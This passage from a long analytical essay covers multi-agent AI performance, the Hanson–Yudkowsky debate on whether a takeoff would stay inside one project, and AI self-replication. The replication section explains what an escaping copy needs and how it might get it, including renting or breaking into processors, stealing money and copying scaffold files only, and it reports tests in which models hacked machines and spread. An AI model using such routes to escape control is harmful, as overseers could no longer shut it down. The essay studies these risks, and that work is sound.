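The researchers proposed, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and hurt when it does better. The reasoning is that a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still takes effort. The rule doesn't fit office work, where a single agent succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time and debate still helped a little. The statistical support is also weak, because the term that sets the threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being related. For two of the benchmarks, each combination had only 20 tasks, so an individual score could easily be off by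 20 percentage points.

If the rule is roughly right, teams of today's kind will help less with a given task as individual models improve, and will eventually stop helping. But teams would still have room to help with harder tasks, because a model that has mastered one benchmark may still fail at most of the work people want from it.

### How errors spread between agents

In the Google and MIT experiments, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, which the researchers inferred from records of each run. They do not mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 54 per cent for centralised teams and 53 per cent for single agents.

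Checking affected which kinds of error occurred. Single agents left out necessary context in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised teams, because the orchestrator could notice what was missing. But teams also made errors that a lone agent can't, such as misreading a message or doing conflicting work. The rate of these errors was 1.8 per cent for centralised teams and 12.4 per cent for hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

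Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had earlier noted in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that teams of agents often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. To find out why, they had experts read 150 records of teams at work and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The full dataset holds more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. The models used, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, and better ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Poor design is also at least partly the fault of the teams' builders, so the low scores of existing teams don't establish a limit on what teams can do.

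Agents that share a workspace have an easier job than a patchwork of separate systems would. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose members work for different people and keep private information, and finds some failures that cannot occur in a team with a shared workspace. For instance, an agent may have to withhold a fact that its partner needs because its own client wants it kept secret. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) lists simpler failures in puzzles that agents solve together. Agents gave incomplete descriptions, assumed that two things matched without checking, or moved before confirming the layout. In each case, the agents failed to build together the picture of the puzzle that a single agent has from the start.

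### A test with customers

Kim, Gu and colleagues used tasks that agents complete without talking to a user. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), Yang and Shi tested the 45 per cent rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They published their plan beforehand and ran about 7,950 conversations, with another model playing the customer. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. All three used the same model as the single agent they were compared with.

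The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. In the main analysis it did worse by an average of 28 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 44. It also did worse in both cases where the rule predicted a gain. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on the team's output, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

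The team had a serious flaw, which the researchers reported themselves. Its orchestrator was never given the technical descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered changes to data, the database agent failed to carry them out exactly as written about three-quarters of the time. This violated one of the study's own conditions for a valid test, so a better team might have lost by less or even won. The flaw also shows how a badly placed boundary between agents can do harm, because the orchestrator made the plans but the database agent had the information needed to give usable orders.

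Yang and Shi describe other 2026 experiments with similar results. In one, a single agent was best or tied for best at every fixed reasoning budget except the smallest. In another, automatically designed teams mostly did worse than simply asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. The teams cost up to ten times as much.

### What the comparisons leave out

These experiments mostly measure which arrangement does more with a given amount of computing. An AI company may care more about finishing sooner. Anthropic has reported that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a company with plenty of chips might accept that if the work took a day instead of a week.

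AI research includes both kinds of work. If a laboratory has 50 independent ideas and enough chips, 50 copies of a model can test them at once, just as the financial agents read different sources. Finding out why a large training run failed is more like the planning game, because each test depends on the result of the last and a clue may lie in the data, the code or the hardware. A single agent that can see all three seems better placed to find the cause than three specialists exchanging summaries. Specialised systems can therefore do much of the work of a general one, though in current practice a general model usually fills the specialist roles. Work that is hard to divide also limits how much time extra copies can save.

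## One project or the whole economy: where a takeoff would happen

Fifty copies of a model testing fifty ideas might all belong to one company, or they might work for fifty rival companies that sell each other their results. AI research could speed up by the same amount either way. But in the first case one company would own all the gains, and if those gains kept growing, the company might outgrow the rest of the world.

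Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debate over several hundred pages whether a takeoff would happen inside a single project or across the whole economy. Their book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects their blog posts from late 2008, a live debate from 2011 and some later papers. "Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff inside a single project.

### Speed and location

Hanson also expected extraordinary growth, though people remember him as the sceptic of the pair. The world economy doubles about every 15 years. Hanson thought history gave reason to watch for a shift, some time in the next century, to growth a hundred or a thousand times as fast, doubling every 5 to 55 days. He guessed the doubling time would be between a week and a month. He objected to Yudkowsky's scenario in which one AI grows within weeks, mostly by its own efforts, from something nobody notices into something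 that can take over the world.

One of Yudkowsky's own models shows that an explosion need not be local. As in Solomonoff's example, the researchers exist as software. Let *y* be the logarithm of computer speed. While the researchers think at a constant speed, Moore's law makes *y* rise steadily. If they run on the computers they design, they think e^*y* times as fast, so

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which goes to infinity at the date *C*. Yudkowsky claimed this curve only for as long as Moore's law would otherwise have held. Like Bostrom's equation, this one can't show whether one group would get far ahead of the others, because it describes a whole civilisation of such researchers.

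### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and uses them only to make better tools. It plans to emerge once its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He was right about what computers would become, and his team had a long head start, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small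 insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the important variable, which he called recursivity. This is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next step. A mouse makes an engineer slightly faster at using a computer, but the engineer's brain stays the same.

Hanson restated his argument in 2014, in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It runs roughly as follows.

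1. Intelligence is skill at a great many mental tasks, and most tasks draw on many modules, whether those are parts of a brain or pieces of software.
2. A system that does well at nearly everything therefore needs thousands of good modules. To become much better at innovation in general, it needs better versions of that many modules.
3. A team that improves a module usually sells access to it. The sales pay for the team's next project, and other people build on the improvement.
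4. A project that keeps its improvements to itself gives up that income. It still has to out-innovate everyone else, and they benefit from the same feedback between better software and faster research.

Hanson couldn't see how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could overtake all the rest together. Industry, by comparison, took thousands of inventions and sits in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who heard that it was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined a blacksmith making it alone.

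Hanson accepted that winners sometimes dominate, and in 2008 he had listed conditions that make competitors' results more or less unequal. Results vary more if they depend on a few crucial choices, if past wins help a competitor win again, or if the first to seize a resource can easily defend it. They vary less if firms need inputs from each other, if information leaks, and if everyone uses the same standards. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. His list holds up better than either man's forecasts because other people can check each item separately.

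### Why Yudkowsky expected them to stay in one place

Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's picture of a mind as a large collection of separate skills. He doubted that anyone could build an AI with human-level ability at biology research alone, since the ability to form hypotheses and plan over long periods would also let it learn many other jobs. He compared such an AI to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. For the same reason, he didn't expect general ability to appear first in a group of narrow systems, which Tomašev and colleagues later called a patchwork AGI.

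He also still believed, based on comparing humans with chimpanzees, that more minds can't substitute for better ones. They can't substitute for time either, since ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred do in a hundred years. If the design of a mind matters more than the number of minds, a project that found a few key changes first could pass rivals with far more resources.

Yudkowsky's more original argument was that AIs would find it hard to share what they learn. In 2008 an AI developer could get raw data from elsewhere, such as a database of chess games, but could not buy what another program had learned from it. Yudkowsky expected this to continue. Two AIs that each form their own concept of an apple in effect think about apples in different languages, even if they run the same source code. Translation is harder still if their designs differ. He thought the same barriers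 would apply to improvements in code, because an AI can alter its own workings far more easily than it can sell the alteration to an AI with another design. The gains, and any further gains built on them, would therefore stay inside one system.

He allowed that developers might deliberately build a family of similar AIs that could exchange what they learned, and that superintelligent AIs could probably overcome the problem. But he thought a takeoff would start before AIs of different designs became sophisticated enough to trade.

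Hanson replied three days later in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that new technologies nearly always begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on one. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once people find out what works, standards form, and anyone who sticks with an unusual design ends up on the margins. He thought the AI designs of 2008 were incompatible because they came from visionaries and few had become products. Commercial developers would have good reasons to match each other's standards, and loners who started from scratch would rarely beat groups that pooled their improvements.

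### Content and architecture

Hanson and Yudkowsky eventually traced much of their disagreement to the relative importance of content and architecture. Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. If most AI developers used a common architecture and their systems improved mainly by accumulating content that everyone could share, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but no project would get far ahead.

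He thought a local takeoff would require someone to find a rapid series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he didn't think even that would be enough. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

Later developments in AI have counted against both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that soon replaced separate designs for translation, speech, images and code. One general method displaced many special ones, as Yudkowsky's view of minds would suggest. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project in which people enter facts about the world by hand. He had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence.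 Modern AI developers do more or less that, and their models long ago surpassed Cyc.

But the data they feed in is mostly text that people wrote. In the comments on "Shared AI Wins", Hanson told Yudkowsky that general rules of reasoning would not get an AI very far, and that it would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Training on the web is one way to do this, and the most general systems still begin with human text. An AI can sometimes do without human content. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human, which Yudkowsky counted as evidence for his side. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed fast progress on narrow tasks.

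Yudkowsky also badly underestimated how much computing power AI would need. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. A small group with one good idea and one good computer now looks unlikely to start a takeoff. The candidates are companies with billions of dollars' worth of chips. This weakens Hanson's argument too, because he was arguing that a project with a tiny share of the world's resources couldn't win.

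The transformer also shows that a powerful architectural insight need not stay within one project. Google published it, and within a few years Google's competitors had built their businesses on it. Yudkowsky could be right that a few ideas matter enormously but wrong about who benefits, if the ideas spread faster than their owner can exploit them.

### What AI systems now trade

Text has largely solved the problem of the two apples. Two models with unrelated internal representations can read the same page, so one agent can use another's notes, code or instructions. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make such exchanges easier between companies. Hanson predicted something close to this, although he expected developers to share modules of knowledge rather than a language.

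Yudkowsky's claim about raw thoughts is still mostly correct. Engineers can sometimes combine the skills of two models by averaging their weights, but usually only if both models descend from the same partly trained network. The internal numbers of separately trained models generally don't match. Yudkowsky foresaw that closely related AIs might be an exception.

Developers get round this by training one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested this against reinforcement learning as a way to improve the reasoning of a model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. After long reinforcement learning of its own, the model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When it instead trained on examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its much larger R1 model, it solved 72.6 per cent. In this test,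 importing the results of learning was cheaper and worked better than repeating the work, whereas Yudkowsky had expected developers to find it easier to repeat all the work.

Distillation is limited because a student model can learn only from the text the teacher model produces, and the teacher's owner can hide the model's reasoning, restrict accounts or keep the model private. Distillation is a good way to catch up with a model that is on sale, but it does little to help anyone surpass it.

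Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far these open-weight models were behind the best closed ones, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average delay was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the old leader. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

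A four-month gap is short enough to support Hanson, but the true gap is probably longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Epoch's estimate, the gap is nearer seven or eight months. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on one unusual test, in which models reason from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture. The gap doesn't seem to be closing either, since Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

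Being behind may matter less once a model is good enough for the work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) said in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. An older model is good enough for a company that wants its accounts software fixed, though it may not be for a company racing to build the next model.

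### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI has also tracked which model led its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the lead up to June 2026. The median stay was about seven weeks, and none of the 17 led for 100 days.

These figures are weaker evidence against a local takeoff than they seem, because Epoch counted models rather than companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times, but a new leader could come from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. It led again from 10 June 2025 with o3-pro, then with GPT-5, and then from 7 October with GPT-5 Pro. Frequent releases shorten each model's time in the lead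 even if no rival is catching up.

Some changes in first place also came from score differences too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 150.5 to 150.0, though the uncertainty on each score is several points. Epoch says several stays in first place would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

The lead has been steadier among countries than among companies. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. No company or country has pulled away for good. Still, the few companies that trade first place mostly share the same suppliers, customers and laws, so this is a much narrower spread than the one Hanson described for farming.

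A larger problem is that the index can include only models that outsiders have tested, and companies keep some of their best models to themselves, at least for a time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software faults before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious security faults, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Mythos had a large effect before most people could use it.

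A local takeoff would probably begin with such a model. If a company used its best system only for its own research, public rankings might show a close race while the real gap widened. If the details redacted from METR's study would help others speed up, as Anthropic believed, then Anthropic's methods were valuable and had not yet leaked.

### Computing power

Chips can't leak in an afternoon the way ideas can. A company with ten times as many chips as its nearest rival can train larger models, run more experiments and use more copies of its AI as researchers. Hanson's list includes such differences in resources, which he expected to make results more unequal.

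So far, followers have reached a given level of ability with much less computing than the leaders used. The Epoch AI data include a speculative estimate that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot, a Chinese company, probably used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which it released with open weights the following January. The two models effectively tied on the index, with 148.2 for Kimi K2.5 and 147.4 for Grok 4. If the estimates are right, Moonshot needed about one eighty-sixth of the computing and released its model about six and a half months later.

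The comparison covers only the final training of each model, not failed experiments or the work of finding out what to try, which a follower can partly skip. It is also evidence only about matching a level that somebody else has already reached. At the frontier, more chips still help, and they will help more if AI takes over the research, because most of a laboratory's workforce would then be AIs running on its chips.

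### Civilisation as the thing that improves

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that it was a mistake to look for the takeoff inside any one system. He wrote that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a person who grew up without these would achieve very little. No individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and he expected the same of an individual AI. He thought civilisation as a whole might build superhuman AI over a long period.

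On this view, recursive self-improvement has been going on for centuries, and we already know how it behaves. Science, for example, produces better instruments, which then improve science. Chollet thought scientific progress had still been roughly linear, because each advance runs into new bottlenecks and leaves fewer easy discoveries. He expected AI to face the same obstacles.

His argument combines a claim about where a takeoff would happen with a claim about how fast it would be. The claim about location is fairly persuasive for present systems, which depend on other people's text, chips and tools. But the individual mind could still be important. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has access to the same books and institutions as the children but can't use them. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the 2011 debate, saying that species without the right architecture were not really competing.

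The claim about speed is weaker. Civilisation's record shows only what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the thinking also improves. Progress has also been less smooth than Chollet suggests. Hanson, who is at least as committed to learning from economic history, believes that the world's growth rate has jumped a few times, most recently with industry. He expected machine intelligence to cause another jump, involving the entire economy.

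Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group wouldn't race ahead of people. AIs could trade improvements with each other, but nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. He compared humans in an economy of such AIs to a country that can't adopt new technology or receive investment.

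Yudkowsky thought that AIs with no concern for people would easily agree to exclude them. Hanson argued that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate humans without endangering those institutions. This gives some reason for hope, but it depends on AIs needing the particular institutions that protect people, and property law has often protected some groups while excluding others. A global takeoff removes the danger that a single project's mistakes or ambitions decide everything, but it leaves open how people would fare among AIs that think much faster than they do.

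### When one project could still pull away

A short lag is less reassuring if growth is fast. Suppose the leader's research output doubles at a fixed rate, and its followers' output follows the same path four months behind.

| Time for output to double | Leader's output compared with a follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | about 170,000 times |

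The last two rows use Hanson's guess at how fast an economy of machine minds might double. At those rates, a lag that hardly matters today could be decisive, even if it got no longer. Followers would have to shorten the lag as growth accelerated. They might manage this with software, because AI could also speed up copying and distilling, but it would be harder with power stations and chip factories.

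The leader could also make copying harder by reserving its best model for research, while selling its second-best and spending the income on chips. Hanson's argument that secrecy would be self-defeating, because a secretive project earns nothing, applies to a company with only one product. A modular system makes secrecy easier, since the company can offer a finished service through a fixed interface while revealing little about how it works.

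Modularity can also favour one project if that project controls a part its rivals cannot buy. Suppose an AI research system needs ten parts, nine are on open sale, and only one company has the tenth. The tenth part might be a training method, a research model or a supply of chips. Rivals can match the company on the other nine parts, but their substitute for the tenth will limit how well they do. Clean interfaces would even help the owner, because it could buy the latest versions of the other nine parts instead of building them.

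Owning a scarce part is not enough. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the machines for printing the most advanced chips, but it can't take off alone. It depends on customers and on suppliers of mirrors and lasers, and they and governments can put pressure on it in return, which is the interdependence on Hanson's list. For a decisive lead, a project would need a part that others can't replace in time, and it would already need to have enough chips, power and data to carry on if its suppliers stopped cooperating. Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

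Governments could create such a lead deliberately. A state that merged its AI companies, or stopped them from publishing and selling abroad, would remove several channels through which improvements now spread. Hanson's list includes legal barriers to sharing for this reason.

AI companies also lose knowledge to competitors when staff change jobs. As models do more of the research, fewer people may understand a company's newest methods, and the models can't move to a competitor. A lead that would once have disappeared in months might therefore last considerably longer.

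## What must be copied for an AI system to replicate

Someone could steal an AI model, but in popular accounts the model escapes by itself and spreads like a computer virus. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the safety group Palisade Research, similarly warned in 2026 that a rogue AI would soon be able to "copy itself to thousands of computers around the world", after which nobody could shut it down. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reprints his remark, along with objections from the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly.

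A frontier AI system is far larger than a virus, and much of what it needs is not in any file.

### What a working copy needs

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) says an agent has replicated when it has copied its weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software the code needs) to other machines without human supervision, and the copy works. Those components are all information, but a working copy also needs physical equipment and someone to pay for it.

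| What the copy needs | How it could get it |
|---|---|
| Weights | By copying the file. If the developer keeps the file private, there is no other source. |
| Serving software | By copying it or downloading one of the free versions. |
| Scaffold and tools | By copying or downloading the programs. Online tools also need accounts. |
| Memory | By copying the agent's notes, which are usually small. |
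| Processors | By renting them, buying them or breaking into someone else's. |
| Power, cooling and a network | From whoever runs the processors, for as long as that lasts. |
| Money and accounts | By earning or stealing them, or from a human helper. |

Leaving out the weights would usually matter more than leaving out the notes. A copy without its notes would have all the model's skill but wouldn't know what it had been doing. If the weights were missing, the copy would have almost no skill unless it could use another model.

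People use the word "replication" for three events that differ greatly in what they require. One is starting another copy on the owner's machines, which AI companies do all the time. The weights, software and chips are already there, and ordinary management software can start more copies when demand rises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes tests in which an agent must balance the load on such a service, including one where an automated process keeps shrinking the service to free up resources. The worry is that the agent might ignore its quota and start unwanted copies, but these would still be on machines the owner can switch off.

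In the films, an AI runs a copy of itself elsewhere, which requires everything in the table to be present at the destination. To reproduce its capacity to improve, the AI would also need a training pipeline, data, and much more computing power. An AI could therefore run elsewhere without getting any closer to an intelligence explosion.

### How large a copy is

The French company Mistral AI publishes the weights of some of its models. According to its *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model has about 1.05 trillion weights (also called parameters), of which 52 billion are active at a time. At one byte each, the weights take up about 1,050 GB. Holding them takes at least fourteen processors with 80 GB of memory each, which leaves 70 GB for working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results for the text it is processing. Servers commonly contain eight such processors, so in practice the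 copy would need two servers.

The model uses only about 5 per cent of its weights at each step, but a copy needs all of them. Its design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into groups of weights and selects a few groups for each token, and the next token may need different ones. This reduces the calculation at each step but not the amount the copy has to store. An operator with fewer processors could keep most of the weights in cheaper memory and fetch them when needed, but the model would run much more slowly. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the requirement to seven processors, usually with some loss of quality.

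Smaller models are far easier to move. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 27 billion weights, runs on a single high-end processor. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* describes models with as few as 3 billion weights, for devices outside data centres.

An agent can also replicate without copying the model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that run on free software such as OpenClaw and send each request to a commercial model over the internet. Anyone can download the software, so such an agent only has to copy a handful of files containing its instructions, character and memories. Even with the software included, the copy might take up only a few megabytes.

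| What the agent copies | Size | 80 GB processors needed at the destination | Time to send at one gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1,050 GB | 14 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B, at one byte per weight | About 27 GB | 1 | Under 4 minutes |
| A scaffold that calls a hosted model | A few megabytes | None | A fraction of a second |

O'Reilly's main objection is the size of the transfer. He compared sending 100 GB through a company network after every break-in to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. The objection is strong for a model like Mistral Large 4, which is ten times that size, but weaker for a 27 GB file, and it doesn't apply to a few megabytes of notes and code.

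The light copy is also cheaper to run. Mistral AI charges $0.70 per million tokens that its model reads and $2.10 per million that it writes. An agent that reads ten million tokens and writes one million each day would cost about $9 a day. If processors rent for $2 an hour each, the two servers for a private copy would cost $768 a day. But they could serve many agents at once, so a private copy might suit a large group of agents.

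### What replication tests have found

In an early test, Chinese researchers gave two open-weight models access to a command line and told them to replicate. Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!* gives success rates of 50 per cent for a Llama model from Meta and 90 per cent for an older Qwen model. Each model had to find out which files it consisted of, then start a new instance on the same computer or a connected one. One attempt ended when the model restarted the computer to fix a fault, which shut the model down. The success rates were high partly because the models didn't have to find a machine, pay for it or avoid detection.

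RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests more of those requirements. Its 20 evaluations cover separate skills, such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of them over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on computers and keeping access to them.

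The Institute cautioned that its tasks are simplified and that the models it had tested were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. A success rate on separate tasks overstates the chance of completing them all in sequence. If replication took four steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, and any failure ended the attempt, about 13 per cent of attempts would succeed. An agent that can notice a failure and try again would do better, provided the failure hasn't alerted anyone.

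Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions have built a prototype computer virus that uses open-weight models to break into machines. It then runs the models on the processors it finds there to work out how to infect more machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the virus in his newsletter *Import AI*.

Palisade tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In each trial, a model had to break into another computer, transfer the necessary files and start a working copy there. Antena 3 reports that Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of trials and a larger model from the previous Qwen version in 19 per cent. In a longer run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers stopped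 it after three steps, while the last copy was still working.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 81 per cent, and GPT-5.4 matched the smaller Qwen model at 33 per cent. Because the weights of Claude and GPT-5.4 are private, the researchers had them install Qwen rather than copies of themselves. The result shows that Claude was good at setting up a model on a machine it had broken into, but not whether it could have obtained its own weights, which are larger and better guarded.

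The researchers had also deliberately put security faults in the target computers. O'Reilly called such test environments "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring in a real company would make the results look much less frightening. The success rates strongly affect spread, because a population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before someone removes it. At a 33 per cent success rate, a copy needs just over three attempts to do that. If only one attempt in a hundred worked against real computers, a copy would need more than a hundred attempts, and each would give someone another chance to notice it.

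In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that might let an AI escape human control. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed on it pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. It covers only models available by mid-2025. Better evidence may be hard to get, because no responsible researcher would release a replicating AI onto the internet to test how far it would spread.

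On 12 October, Anthropic announced newer results from tests involving cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the separate steps of replication but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, completed it in a simplified test with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

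The same researchers showed that 15 cheap Android television boxes could together run a fairly large model, though slowly, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. A common way to split a model is to give each device some of its layers. Every token then has to pass through all the devices in turn, and the model stops if someone unplugs one and no spare takes over. The weights are therefore still tightly coupled even when they are spread across 15 devices. Insecure devices are common. In 2025, the Kimwolf network included more than 1.8 million hijacked devices.

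Independent tests would be useful because Anthropic's forecast extrapolates from a trend in simplified tests, and the company sells private models that compete with open-weight ones. Its researchers were unsure what form replication would take. They suggested a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a model that quickly breaks into data centres, or one that cheats people out of computing credits.

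### Copying the ability to improve

An AI that had reached new machines would still need much more equipment to build a successor. According to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Mistral Large 4, on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 processors. The model has 675 billion weights at one byte each, and an H200 has 141 GB of memory, so five are enough to hold the finished model. Training therefore took 600 times as many processors as storing one copy does. An AI that took control of 600 separate sites with five processors each would have 3,000, but ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, and the usual way of training depends on those faster links.

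To build and train new models, an escaped copy would also need the data, the training software and the judgement to use them well. Anthropic's published timeline of AI development places agents that can build and train models by themselves in the future, dated "20XX?". AI can't yet do this even with a developer's staff and data centres, and an escaped copy would have to do it without them.

The copy could still make smaller improvements by editing its own scaffold, although those gains run out if the weights stay the same. It might also train a small set of added weights, as SEAL does.

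An escaped agent could even improve without doing any training. If its scaffold works with many models, it can switch to a better one when a developer releases it, and so benefit from training that somebody else paid for. However, it would have no lead over anyone else who downloaded the same model. The new model might also behave differently, whereas copies of the same weights share the same trained dispositions.

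### Which way modularity cuts

An AI system that depends on many outside parts is harder to copy completely. A thief who takes the weights but not the scaffold may get a noticeably weaker system. The AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40 per cent over a minimal one, although the difference has since narrowed. If the system also relies on a private database or a second model at another company, the thief has to obtain those too.

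This protection lasts only while the missing parts are hard to replace. Clean interfaces make them easy to replace, and the common standards that let companies combine their agents and tools would also help an escaped copy. Palisade's tests used the Qwen weights in place of those of Claude and GPT. A developer that wants modularity to hinder theft therefore has to keep some important part private and hard to imitate.

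Modularity also makes partial copies easier, because an agent can copy its small parts and rent the large ones. In the discussion of *Personality self-replicators*, the author stressed that such an agent doesn't need to be able to steal or run a model. It still needs a working account, and only a few companies offer models good enough for long tasks, so those companies would be well placed to cut it off. Partly for this reason, the author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20 per cent, not counting scams that people start.

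That dependence could weaken as small models improve. An agent that now has to rent a frontier model might later be able to rely on an open-weight one. It could then use a hosted model while its account lasted and run its own when the account closed. The author expects that, past some level of ability, agents that copy only their files and agents that copy their weights will mostly merge into a single threat.

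## When separate parts act as one agent

A group of AI agents can be modular and still pursue a single goal, whether for a long or a short time. Similarly, a football manager can replace one player during a match without changing the other ten, and the team pursues one aim for all ninety minutes, but a year later some of its players may be playing for the other side.

*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) considers a group of AIs that are each generally intelligent and work together so closely that it might make sense to treat the group as one AI. Ngo compares the group to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. Millions of humans were able to take over the world by learning from one another, though no single human was clever enough to do it alone.

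Such a collective differs from a network trained end to end, whose parts are all fitted to one objective, and from Drexler's services, which each have a bounded task. Its members can do each other's jobs, may each pursue large goals of their own, and cooperate only as far as it suits them. To act as one agent, they need something that unifies them, which could be copied weights, a shared training objective, open communication or a coordinator that assigns the work.

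### Where unity comes from

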